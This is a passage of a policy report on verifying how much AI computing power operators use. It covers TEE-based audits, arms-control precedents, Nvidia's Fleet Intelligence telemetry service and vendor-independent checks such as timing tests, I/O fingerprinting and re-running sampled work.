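In a jointly secured cluster, the auditor supplies and guards the computers, and the operator controls everything that leaves the room. Baker and colleagues describe how the operator's staff would block radio signals, perhaps with a metal enclosure around the room, and check people for storage devices on their way out. The operator's staff would also watch the auditor's staff at work and read each result before it left.

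For a six-terabyte log, the "cluster" could be one server in a locked room. The auditor would also need AI accelerators to repeat parts of a declared training run. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe something larger, a whole data centre that rival states have both checked. They think such a centre, together with monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres, could make rules on AI computing verifiable within a few years if states made a serious effort.

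The same room could also be used for questions that no program can answer. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests letting a person read the detailed records there under supervision and leave with only what they can remember. An AI agent might eventually do the reading instead, with stronger guarantees that only its conclusion gets out. Nuclear arms inspectors have long accepted similar conditions. Baker and colleagues note that the host's representatives accompany them throughout.

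### One audit from log to answer

An operator could combine a sealed log with a trusted execution environment to report the total for its 10,000 H100s:

1. *Logging.* Software on each host computer collects the readings, signs them and stores them in encrypted form. Every hour the operator combines the fleet's hashes into one and sends it to the auditor. After 90 days the auditor has 2,160 hashes, about 69 kilobytes in all.
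2. *Agreeing on the program.* Both sides read a short program that applies the compute formula to each interval, adds up the results and counts missing readings. Each side compiles it and checks that they get the same fingerprint.
3. *Starting the protected environment.* The operator starts the program in a protected virtual machine. The auditor checks the attestation report to confirm that the agreed program is running.
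4. *Loading the log.* The operator checks the report too, and only then gives the virtual machine the key to the log. The program recomputes every hash and stops if any of them differs from the auditor's list.
5. *Releasing the answer.* The program signs a message in a fixed format: $3.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, with 0.4% of readings missing. The operator reads the message before passing it on. Because the program rounds to two digits, the message has almost no room for hidden data.

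The auditor has to allow for the missing readings, which cover 0.4% of the fleet's time. The chips could have done another $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP if they had run at full speed during that time. The operator keeps the sealed log in case of a dispute.

This procedure does not correct false readings. If the operator's driver reported only a quarter of the real tensor activity, the program would calculate $0.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Every hash would match, and the auditor would receive a properly signed total below the threshold.

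The operator could also leave work out of the log. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out that an operator could start a second protected virtual machine beside the one the auditor checks, and neither machine would have any information about the other. If 1% of the capacity of 10,000 GPUs went unreported, the hidden work would reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in about 100 days. That is a tenth of the EU's threshold, but it is the strict limit in a treaty the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed.

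Settings that the fingerprint doesn't cover are another weak point. If the program reads the H100's peak rate from a separate file, the operator can halve the total by halving the rate in that file. Gloria Z thinks such omissions may be the most likely way for these systems to fail. They were a major theme of a security firm's audit of WhatsApp's private AI service. The agreed program should therefore contain the peak rates itself.

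If the protected environment is insecure, an operator who hosts the machine could extract the signing key and sign any total it liked, while an auditor who hosts it could read the whole log. Vendors don't promise to stop a skilled physical attack in either case.

A national regulator can probably accept running this step in the operator's building, because a company that faked the report would risk prosecution and its employees might reveal the fraud. Rival states would do better to run the step in a jointly secured room.

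### Precedents from arms control

Arms inspectors face a similar problem, since a state may be willing to prove that an object is a warhead but not to show how the warhead works.

#### Information barriers

The radiation from a nuclear warhead reveals details of its design. An information barrier is a sealed device that analyses measurements of this radiation and shows the inspector only a red or green light, indicating, for example, whether the object contains weapons-grade plutonium. A working group of the US energy and defence departments set out the basic requirements in 1999, in *The Functional Requirements and Design Basis for Information Barriers*. The host must be sure that no classified information gets out, and the inspector must be sure that the light is correct. Britain and Norway later built a prototype together, but no treaty has yet relied on an information barrier to inspect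 warheads.

The agreed program in the worked example is an information barrier in software. A practice from warhead research would suit it well. The two sides build several identical devices, and the inspector picks at random which one to use and which to take apart. An auditor could choose its analysis server in the same way.

Inspectors verifying a warhead can test their radiation detector on a known sample, then use it to measure the warhead directly. A compute auditor instead relies on counters inside the accelerator being inspected, and receives the readings through the operator's own software.

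#### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets one member state demand an inspection of a site in another. Under the "managed access" rules in Part X of its Verification Annex, the inspected state may protect its secrets by removing sensitive papers, covering equipment and logging off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals relevant to the treaty. It may also ask inspectors to pick some of the buildings at random and enter only those.

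In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has covered or closed is unrelated to the suspected violation. Compute audits could adopt this rule. An operator that refused to open part of its log would then have to give the auditor other evidence, for example by repeating that part of the work in a jointly secured cluster. Audits can also use random selection and narrow tests, by opening random parts of a sealed log and asking yes-or-no questions.

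The main difference from chemical weapons inspections is that a finished computation leaves almost nothing on the chip, whereas chemicals leave residues that inspectors may find long after production has stopped. Managed access is therefore useless unless the operator kept a log while the computation ran. The precedent is also weaker than the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention suggests, because states have practised challenge inspections but no member demanded a real one in the convention's first 25 years.

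#### Missile telemetry under START

The START treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, took nearly the opposite approach. Article X required each side to broadcast the measurements its long-range missiles made during test flights. Neither side could encrypt or jam these broadcasts, except in a limited number of tests. After a flight, the testing side handed over recordings and the data needed to interpret them, which the other side could use to estimate how heavy a load the missile could carry. New START, the 2010 successor, reduced the exchange to at most five launches a year on each side.

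START's requirement that each party explain its telemetry recordings is the best precedent for asking a vendor to define its counters. The treaty's negotiators recognised that raw telemetry is of limited use to someone who doesn't know what each value means. A compute treaty could require both the readings and their definitions.

Operators would probably be less willing to share raw data than the START governments were. Missile tests were rare, whereas an operator's accelerators run all day and their readings describe its whole business. Each government could also check the tapes it received by recording the other's broadcasts with its own ships and aircraft, but an auditor can't read an accelerator's counters from outside the building. Under START, each government got its rival's telemetry in exchange for its own. A company under audit gets nothing similar from a regulator, so it has more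 reason to insist on sending only a total.

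## What Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence discloses, and to whom

NVIDIA already collects far more data from other companies' data centres than the single total an operator might send a regulator. Its Fleet Intelligence service began as an optional dashboard, but on 30 November 2026 the company announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud providers that specialise in renting out AI accelerators) outside the United States to use the service, so that American officials can check where its chips are.

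### From a dashboard to an export-control tool

NVIDIA first described the software in December 2025 as an opt-in service for finding overheating machines, failing parts and idle chips. The announcement didn't mention smuggling, and it repeated that NVIDIA's GPUs have no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. TRT World reported that NVIDIA had privately demonstrated another use for the software, estimating a chip's location from the delay in its communication with NVIDIA's servers.

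The service became generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It is free, and NVIDIA offers it to cloud tenants as well as GPU owners and operators.

NVIDIA then required cloud providers in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official NVIDIA Cloud Partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which cites Bloomberg. Partners get a public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips, so few would lightly turn the status down. Other customers could still decline to enrol, and NVIDIA didn't automatically receive location data from everyone who used the software.

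NVIDIA went further in November, announcing that it will require neoclouds outside the United States to use the service for audits by BIS, the American export-control agency. Three days later, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he described Fleet Intelligence as technology "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", but added that no company could stop smuggling alone.

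Senators asked Huang about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer under investigation in the United States. He said chips often sit in boxes at a data centre for weeks or months before anyone sets them up, The Korea Times reports. NVIDIA had tried to inspect Megaspeed's shipments and got the impression that Megaspeed didn't want it to look in every box. NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its no-sale list in summer 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘I need to be more careful’* (2026). Huang said NVIDIA had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

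Fleet Intelligence wouldn't have helped with those boxes, because it can't report on a computer that nobody has switched on.

Reports signed with a key from inside a GPU might also help expose empty server shells, which can fool a visitor but can't produce that signature. American prosecutors have accused people linked to the server maker Super Micro of helping to divert about $2.5 billion worth of NVIDIA-powered servers to China. According to Tom's Hardware, the alleged scheme used dummy server shells, and the real machines travelled onward after inspections.

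### From the operator's machine to the official

The data passes through these stages:

1. *The agent.* The operator installs a small program on each Linux server. Its documentation, by NVIDIA (2026), lists GPU power, temperature, clock speeds, utilisation, memory and error events among the things it monitors. It also covers the host computer's processor, disk, network and drivers. The agent only reads, so it can't change a setting or stop a job.
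2. *The upload.* The agent keeps its readings in a local database and sends them to NVIDIA's cloud service. An operator can have it write a sample to a file first, to see what would leave the building.
3. *The integrity check.* On chips that support attestation in this service, the agent collects the chip's signed report and passes it to NVIDIA's attestation service. That service sends Fleet Intelligence a pass or a fail.
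4. *The dashboard.* The operator sees its machines in "compute zones", groups enrolled at the same physical or cloud location, and can download reports. It can also query its inventory, alerts and errors with a program that NVIDIA supplies.
5. *The official.* According to NVIDIA, the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. NVIDIA hasn't explained whether an official gets a downloaded report, a login or a live check.

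If the operator downloads an inventory and emails it to BIS, the operator can edit it first. NVIDIA could prevent this by signing the report or sending it to BIS directly. It is also unclear who verifies the chips. In NVIDIA's announcement, customers do, whereas TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* describes NVIDIA as verifying them during BIS inspections.

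NVIDIA has published the agent's source code so that customers can examine what it collects. The agent builds on GPUd, an open-source monitoring program, and on DCGM, the monitoring software that supplies many of the readings. NVIDIA distributes some of DCGM's components in packages labelled proprietary, although it describes DCGM as open source. The GPU's firmware is closed, and the cloud and attestation services run on NVIDIA's own computers. An outsider can therefore check what the agent sends, but not how the chip produced a reading or how NVIDIA handles it afterwards.

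Open code also makes the agent easy to modify. An operator could compile a version that reports half the real power draw. The modified agent couldn't forge the chip's attestation report, because the chip signs it, but NVIDIA doesn't describe a signature on the ordinary readings. Passing the integrity check doesn't show that those readings are accurate either.

### What NVIDIA hasn't specified

NVIDIA's announcement states the requirement in one sentence, which sets no deadline and doesn't define "neocloud". TecnoAndroid also notes that NVIDIA hasn't said exactly how it will verify location during audits. To comply, a neocloud would need to know whether the rule covers chips it already owns or only new orders. An auditor would want to know who can start a check and how much warning the operator gets.

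TechRadar adds that NVIDIA has disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties. NVIDIA can still stop selling to a company, as it did with Megaspeed, but that threat is weaker against buyers who get their chips through intermediaries. Huang told senators that the smuggled chips came from "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer".

It is also unclear what NVIDIA will do when an agent stops reporting. The operator may have retired the server, lost its connection or shipped the machine to China, and the dashboard would look much the same in each case. NVIDIA could compare the serial numbers it shipped with those that still report, then ask about the missing ones, but it hasn't said that it will. It will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery, so it would have staff it could send to check.

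#### Why 100,000 GPUs isn't a coverage rate

NVIDIA says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, ten times the fleet in this report's running example. But as TradingCenter's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* points out, nobody can calculate what percentage this is without knowing how many GPUs the service is supposed to cover.

NVIDIA hasn't published how many of its data-centre GPUs are in neoclouds outside the United States, so the totals here are hypothetical. If all the enrolled GPUs were in that group, coverage would be 20% for a total of 500,000 GPUs and 5% for a total of 2 million.

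The enrolled GPUs may not belong to the companies the new requirement affects. One early user was Lambda, an American neocloud that the requirement doesn't affect. The service also covers fewer chips than NVIDIA operates itself, since NVIDIA says it runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own DGX Cloud.

A useful coverage figure would count only neoclouds outside the United States. NVIDIA would have to publish how many GPUs it knows they have, how many of those are enrolled, and how many passed a check in the past month. The number that passed could be much lower than the number enrolled, because H100s can be enrolled but can't take the integrity check.

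### How far it answers the five audit questions

The service answers some of an auditor's five questions better than others, and it does less for the 10,000 H100s than for newer chips.

| Audit question | On H100s | On Blackwell and Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, and which model? | Serial numbers reported by software | A signed check, daily or on demand |
| Where? | Network address and compute zone | The same, perhaps with an estimate from timing |
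| How many operations? | Utilisation, power and clock speed | The same |
| Training or inference? | No answer, though the readings contain clues | The same |
| Which AI model? | Nothing | Nothing |

Fleet Intelligence's strongest evidence is about a chip's identity, but only on the two newest generations. An operator of H100s, which are older, could sell a chip and keep reporting its serial number.

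**Location** is harder to establish than a dashboard map suggests. Suppose an operator in Kuala Lumpur sends some Blackwell servers to Guangzhou, keeps the agents running there and routes their traffic through its old office. The chips are genuine, so they would pass the integrity check, and their network address would still be Malaysian. Timing could expose the move. The cities are about 2,500 kilometres apart, so the detour adds at least 25 milliseconds to each reply. The operator can't reduce that minimum because it is set by the speed of light in fibre.

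Timing works less well near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a reply showing that a chip is within 200 kilometres of Hanoi would not establish whether it is in Vietnam or China. Timing checks may also be unavailable on H100s. According to TRT World, the feature relies on the confidential-computing functions of NVIDIA's latest GPUs, and in December 2025 the company was still exploring ways to support older ones.

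The agent's documentation lists utilisation but not tensor activity, which Pedersen and colleagues' method requires to estimate the **number of operations**. If "utilisation" has NVIDIA's usual meaning, an auditor couldn't use it to confirm that a busy fleet had stayed below $10^{25}$ FLOP. The agent already depends on DCGM, which can supply tensor activity on H100s, so adding the metric looks like a modest change.

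Fleet Intelligence doesn't label work as training or inference. But its agent collects power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, four of the readings that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier used. If NVIDIA stores these readings often enough, it could probably work out when many of its customers were training models. Operators have reason to ask how long NVIDIA keeps the data and who inside the company can see it, especially since NVIDIA develops its own AI models.

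The service does not identify the AI model or the customer who rented the chip. TradingCenter gives the example of a server that stays in the same room while its operator switches access from an authorised customer to somebody else. Every location check would return the same result before and after the switch.

### Disclosure to a government and access for an auditor

BIS wants to know whether exported chips are still where they are allowed to be. A compute auditor also needs to know what the chips did, and needs enough raw evidence to challenge the vendor's conclusions. Fleet Intelligence serves BIS's purpose much better than the auditor's. NVIDIA decides what the agent collects by default, stores the readings and issues the verdict on each chip, so an auditor who received only the verdict would be relying on NVIDIA's judgment.

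The Megaspeed case shows why that isn't enough. Before the hearing, according to Tom's Hardware, Huang had defended NVIDIA's dealings with Megaspeed by saying that NVIDIA had "counted every one" of the GPUs Megaspeed deployed. He then told senators that Megaspeed had obstructed some inspections. Both statements could be true if the obstructed inspections were of GPUs still in boxes, but nobody outside NVIDIA can check the count.

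It was also unclear who at NVIDIA was responsible for such checks. Lawmakers said that Huang had portrayed the general counsel, Tim Teter, as responsible for export compliance, but that Teter told them he wasn't. NVIDIA is now recruiting a chief compliance officer who will report to the chief executive and the board. That should make responsibility clearer, though it doesn't make the checks independent.

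Auditors in other countries face a further problem because BIS enforces American law. Under NVIDIA's announcement, a German neocloud would have to run the tool for BIS's benefit, but a German regulator would gain no right to the same data. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council raised a similar concern when he warned that reporting to Washington would worry friendly governments and their companies.

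Giving an independent auditor access would take little technical work. The agent can send its readings to any server that accepts OpenTelemetry, a widely used open format for monitoring data, so a regulator could require the operator to send the auditor a copy. The query program can also hold keys for several accounts, which would let one auditor look through the inventories of several operators. NVIDIA would have to confirm that an operator can issue a read-only key.

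The auditor would also need each chip's original report to run its own integrity comparison instead of accepting NVIDIA's pass or fail result.

### What an open monitoring page revealed

In October 2026 Lava, an Israeli security company, identified 32 NVIDIA B300s in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned operator, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Lava found them without help from NVIDIA or China Telecom. The B300 is a Blackwell GPU that American rules bar from export to China.

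Lava found the chips through DCGM Exporter, an NVIDIA tool that publishes GPU readings on a web page for the data centre's monitoring software to collect. Operators are supposed to keep that page inside their own network, but some leave it reachable from the internet, sometimes without a password.

The headline goes further than the finding, because Lava couldn't establish where the chips were. China Telecom provides network connections to other companies and operates outside China, so a server with an address in its network may belong to another company or be outside China. The page could also be fake, since anyone can publish one that lists GPUs they don't have. Still, smuggling is plausible, since Taiwan had indicted nine people in August over illegal exports of B300s to China.

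NVIDIA didn't deny the finding. A spokesperson called the diversion of controlled products "a drop in the bucket", putting it at less than half of one percent in recent court cases. The spokesperson added that "tens of millions of GPUs" were in service in approved countries.

Thirty-two chips provide very little compute. At 40% utilisation, they would need about 11 years to do $10^{25}$ FLOP with 16-bit numbers. But NVIDIA's percentage could still represent a lot of compute. Half of one percent of 20 million GPUs would be 100,000, about as many as Fleet Intelligence covers. If those were H100s and somebody assembled them in one place, they could do the same run in about three days. This is only an illustration, because NVIDIA didn't explain what its percentage is a share of, and its tens of millions of GPUs may include gaming cards.

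The episode is encouraging for auditors because ordinary telemetry was enough to identify a restricted chip from outside. It is also a warning to operators, because DCGM Exporter normally gives each GPU's model, unique identifier and host name along with its readings, and on some clusters it adds job names. A competitor who found such a page could watch the machines for months.

The Fleet Intelligence agent can serve readings in the same format on a page hosted on the operator's machine. Before installing the agent on 10,000 accelerators, an operator should make sure nobody outside its network can reach that page. Otherwise, a requirement meant to make chips easier to trace could expose the readings of companies that comply.

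### The rules behind the requirement

NVIDIA announced the requirement while Congress was deciding whether to make something similar compulsory. The Chip Security Act had not become law by early December, but its chances had improved sharply. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the committee chairman, Tim Scott, cleared it for the final version of the annual defence bill shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century.

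According to Eastland, the Act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. An earlier version, passed by a House committee in March, gave the department up to a year to impose the rule and accepted mechanisms in software, firmware or hardware, as well as "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman (2026) quotes that version in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post whose author claims no legal expertise.

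Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections needn't be random, so an operator could move chips before the inspectors came. The objection is sound, and it also applies to a software check at a predictable time. The drafted bill might also accept a company's statement. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists "company attestations" among the options, alongside inspections and location signals. Such an attestation would presumably be the company's own declaration, not a signed report from a chip.

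The same article reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately assured him they could implement the tracking measures. They never put this in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond when the magazine asked. NVIDIA's trade association had meanwhile called the measures potentially infeasible. That position became harder to defend once NVIDIA started promoting Fleet Intelligence as a way to verify location.

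The bill would also require chipmakers to tell the government when they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, according to *US Lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026). The more telemetry NVIDIA collects, the more suspicious cases it would have to report, so vendors that preferred not to know could monitor less. A compulsory tracking mechanism would limit their ability to do this.

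#### The remote-access rule

A location check can't detect a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia over the internet. The Commerce Department addressed this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the rule requires a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries. An operator may also need a licence to start supplying such a company from covered chips it already has.

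The rule works through the export of chips. A separate bill that the House has passed, the Remote Access Security Act, would regulate remote access directly by letting the department require licences for remote use that posed a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. NVIDIA says it is applying the new rule worldwide and supports legislation to give the rule a firmer legal basis.

Fleet Intelligence doesn't give an operator or an official the evidence that this rule calls for. To decide whether a customer received "significant" computing power, someone has to identify the customer and add up its use. Avellar and Grunewald's compute provisioning audit would do this from billing records and cluster logs. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA has set its own condition, under which customers outside China must account for at least 51% of the computing services that a cloud provider sells.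 A list of machines and locations can't show whether a provider meets that condition either, and the answer could depend on whether the provider measures sales by revenue, chip-hours or FLOP.

#### Chinese regulators' questions

The Chinese internet regulator that summoned NVIDIA over the H20 has also questioned whether location features could give the United States access to secure systems, according to TRT World. NVIDIA firmly denies that they can.

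Public information about Fleet Intelligence supports NVIDIA on the narrow point that a customer who distrusts the agent can delete it and the chip will keep working. But neoclouds outside the United States will soon have to keep it installed.

Read literally, the requirement includes neoclouds in China. They would have to send data about their machines to an American company so that an American agency could audit them, which the Chinese government seems very unlikely to allow. NVIDIA hasn't said whether it will make an exception.

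## Cross-checking without the vendor's help

Fleet Intelligence leaves NVIDIA in control of both the readings and the verdict on each chip. Some researchers want audits that need nothing from the vendor. They argue that an auditor who can measure an accelerator's activity from outside doesn't have to trust the chip or its maker.

Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this case most forcefully in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, written with a treaty between rival states in mind. The paper recommends that researchers largely give up trying to build accelerators that both sides can trust. One reason is that researchers have hidden a malicious change in a chip by altering only the chemical treatment of its silicon. This adds no circuits and is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope, so it would weaken the microscope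 inspections that Baker and colleagues propose. Another is that three decades of work on electronics that both sides can trust for nuclear arms control have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

Baker and colleagues partly agree. A device outside the accelerator can be simple, come from a supplier the auditor trusts, and be added to existing machines. But it has to infer what the chip did, whereas a feature inside the chip can read the code and data directly. They therefore think external devices suit agreements in which a small undeclared share of the computing would do little harm.

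### Timing the chip's answers

An auditor can learn something about how busy a GPU is by giving it a task and timing the answer, because other work on the same chip slows the task down. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, built four tests on this principle, for a setting in which the auditor trusts neither the GPU nor its host computer:

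1. *A search puzzle.* The GPU looks for an input whose hash falls below a set value. It can only keep trying inputs, and each attempt ties up about a megabyte of memory.
2. *A chain of calculations.* The GPU squares a very large number again and again. Each step needs the previous result, so extra processors can't shorten a chain. The GPU works on many chains at once, using its general-purpose arithmetic units.
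3. *A matrix puzzle.* This is another search, but each attempt multiplies two large matrices, which occupies the circuits that do most AI arithmetic.
4. *A memory test.* The auditor first fills part of the GPU's memory with random data. At an unannounced moment it sends a fresh number, and the GPU has to compute a hash that mixes this number with the stored data. If the data has moved to the host computer's slower memory, the answer comes late.

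The auditor doesn't need a GPU of its own to check the matrix puzzle. To test whether $C$ really is the product of $A$ and $B$, it picks a random vector $r$ and checks that

$$A(Br) = Cr$$

Each check involves only multiplying matrices by vectors. In exact arithmetic, a wrong product passes one check at most half the time. Monfared and colleagues use five checks, so a wrong product passes all of them at most once in 32 times. For their matrices, which have 32,768 rows and columns, the five checks take about 2,200 times less arithmetic than the full matrix multiplication.

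Monfared and colleagues ran the first two tests on a T4, a small data-centre GPU from 2018, and the other two on an H100. They then repeated each test while a language model ran on the same GPU. The search puzzle took longer beside a model that used 2 gigabytes of memory, and longer still beside one that used 9. The matrix puzzle also slowed down more with larger models. Work on the general-purpose units affected the chains most, so an auditor who used both the matrix puzzle and the chains could tell which part of the chip was busy.

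The memory test gave the clearest result. With 60 gigabytes of test data, the H100 took over 350 milliseconds longer to respond when the data was in the host's memory rather than its own. A model with 72 billion parameters took up so much GPU memory that some of the test data no longer fit, which was detectable from the delay.

Reaching a verdict with the puzzles is slow because search times depend heavily on luck. Solving times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so an auditor would need about 380 solved puzzles to estimate the average to within 10% with 95% confidence. The times for the chains vary much less.

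The three computing tests run continuously, and in the experiments they raised power use, took up memory and noticeably slowed the language model. The memory test ran at random intervals of up to two minutes and had almost no effect on power or speed. However, its 60 gigabytes of test data leave only a quarter of an H100's usual 80 gigabytes of memory for other work.

This makes the memory test most useful for chips that the operator says are idle. If the operator declared 3,000 of its 10,000 H100s as spare capacity, the auditor could fill their memory with data and check at random that no large model had replaced it. Cankaya also suggests using the test to overwrite all the memory in a group of machines with random data, so that nothing undeclared remains. This would take tens of minutes for the working memory and hours for the built-in drives.

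None of the four tests gives a FLOP count. A late answer shows that something else was using the chip, but not what it was. Monfared and colleagues present their measurements as indicators, not proof. They haven't set a threshold between normal and suspicious times, so they report no false-alarm or missed-case rates. They also propose recognising a GPU model by its characteristic rounding errors, but all H100s round alike, so the auditor would learn that an H100 had answered but not which one.

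The equipment is cheap because a basic version needs only a server and an accurate clock. Finer distinctions require a probe very close to the machine. According to Cankaya, a computer reads its own memory in 0.07 to 0.2 microseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can tell these two operations apart.

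### Fingerprinting what enters and leaves

A secret training run is worth little if nobody can get the resulting model out of the building or sell its answers. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, an Oxford paper with the same lead author, therefore propose monitoring the data centre's connections to the outside world instead of its chips. A gateway on every line would work like this:

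1. The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message, and sends packets on at fixed times.
2. It hashes the contents in groups of packets and sends the auditor only the hashes.
3. A splitter in the optical fibre copies this outgoing line. The operator can therefore see everything the auditor receives and recompute every hash.
4. The operator stores the data itself, with a record of which job each hash belongs to.
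5. The auditor later picks some of the hashes at random. The operator has to produce data that matches them, and the two sides check it in a closed facility.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors. The auditor can supply the processor that computes the hashes, and the operator relies on the splitter, which is essentially two glass fibres fused together. Both sides can inspect the splitter under a microscope.

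Storage would be affordable. Cankaya and colleagues assume that each GPU produces 2,000 tokens a second and that the data centre wraps every token in about 200 bytes of formatting. 10,000 H100s would then send out 4 gigabytes a second, or 126 petabytes a year. At the paper's price of €500 for a 28-terabyte drive, storing a year's output would take about €2.3 million worth of drives, less than 1% of what the chips cost. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic. An operator that kept the tokens and rebuilt the formatting when needed would store far less.

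Traffic between the chips is much harder to store in full than traffic leaving the fleet. The NVLink connections from one H100 chip can carry 900 gigabytes a second, counting both directions, which is more than 200 times the estimated outgoing traffic of the whole fleet. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that taps inside a cluster should log only a random sample.

The difference matters for training runs, because most of their traffic never leaves the cluster. At the gateway, an auditor would see training data enter and perhaps a finished model leave, with little in between. If the operator kept the model inside and sold access to it, its answers would pass through the gateway. The operator would have to attribute them to some declared model, and re-running a sample on that model should give different answers.

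Cankaya and colleagues have only simulated the gateway in software. The simulation handles about 39 megabits a second, whereas this fleet's traffic would need about 32,000. The components for a real gateway exist, though. The German stock exchange uses 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, and one reprogrammable chip costing about $4,000 could compute the hashes fast enough. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months.

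The design also assumes that data can leave only through the gateway, so somebody has to guard the building, check its cables and watch for radio signals. Even then, small variations in an AI model's answers could carry hidden data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leak could, in the worst case, reach 40 megabits a second for 200,000 GPUs, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. For 10,000 GPUs it would take about 46 days. To close the leak, the auditor would have to be able to reproduce the answers exactly.

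### Re-running a sample

Hashes show that the operator hasn't changed its records. To find out whether the records are true, the auditor has to repeat some of the work. Cankaya proposes doing this inside the operator's building, on at least three small, isolated computer clusters, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. All the clusters receive the same data, and a result leaves the room only if they agree on it. This is a version of the jointly secured cluster in which no single machine has to satisfy both sides.

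These clusters can even contain accelerators that nobody trusts. A small, simple computer gives the accelerator the inputs but withholds the operator's claimed output, then compares that output with the accelerator's. A rigged accelerator wouldn't have the answer it needed to fake.

The number of records an auditor needs to sample doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. If 300 randomly chosen records all pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the records are false. With 3,000 records, the limit falls to 0.1%. Detecting a large hidden training run takes fewer samples. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s do about $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in a year, and a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP would be 8% of that. If the operator had falsely recorded such a run as other work, 37 samples drawn in proportion to the compute they represent would have a 95% chance of including part of it,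 but sampling can't find work that left no record.

Cankaya's system would capture evidence of every pass through a model, because knowing the total FLOP, or the split between training and inference, wouldn't be enough to enforce the rules Cankaya expects in a treaty, such as a ban on using an approved model for fraud. An auditor who only has to check a threshold could accept a much simpler design.

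#### Getting the same answer twice

Re-running the same work on another machine can give slightly different numbers, because computers round after every addition and the total therefore depends on the order of the additions. According to Cankaya, the auditor can reproduce the original order if the operator records five things: the chip model, the exact weights, how it divided the model among chips, the software versions, and how many requests it processed together at each step. Only the last changes while the system is running.

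Cankaya has reproduced the rounding of a 4-billion-parameter model using software not yet optimised for speed. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues warned that emulating an AI chip costs about 10,000 times as much as using one. These may be different tasks, since Cankaya imitates only the order of the arithmetic and not the whole chip. Operators have also made progress. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software that makes a large commercial model give identical results every time, apparently with little loss of speed.

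Training is harder to check than inference. An auditor can choose two successive saved versions of a model at random and repeat the training between them. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might construct a false record that passes this test, and they list further checks, such as requiring a random starting point and a random data order, and testing whether each saved version has memorized the data it was most recently trained on. Researchers have tried these checks in only a few experiments. A random data order is also impossible when the model generates its own data during training, which is common in reinforcement learning.

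A failed match isn't proof of cheating, because a software bug or a cosmic ray can also change a result. Cankaya thinks the two sides need to agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch, since an auditor that treated every error as a violation would soon wreck the agreement.

#### Proofs instead of a closed room

Cryptography might eventually make the closed room unnecessary. With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator can prove that it ran a calculation correctly without showing the data. The best system that Cankaya cites takes 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Ten A100s could produce about 1,080 proofs a day, enough to limit false records to 0.28%. But the largest models are far bigger, and the usual systems require the operator to publish the model's architecture. The proofs also use whole-number arithmetic, so they don't yet reproduce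 an accelerator's rounding.

### Power meters and other sensors

Electricity use is the easiest thing to measure from outside. Baker and colleagues also consider sensors for temperature and electromagnetic emissions. An auditor would use the readings for compute accounting, making the same three comparisons as with telemetry.

Power meters are good at showing whether chips are idle. A year-long run of $10^{25}$ FLOP at 40% utilisation would occupy about 800 H100s. Each draws up to 700 watts when busy, so the run could use over half a megawatt. If the operator had declared those chips idle, a meter would reveal the discrepancy within hours. But the total might look normal if the operator had declared them busy with other work.

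Total energy use also gives an upper limit on the amount of computation, but the limit is rarely useful. An H100 that did $10^{15}$ FLOP per second at 700 watts would need about 1.9 gigawatt-hours for $10^{25}$ FLOP. Ten thousand H100s running at that rate would use that much energy in about 12 days. The limit also isn't strict, because a chip that runs more slowly at a lower voltage can do more arithmetic with the same energy.

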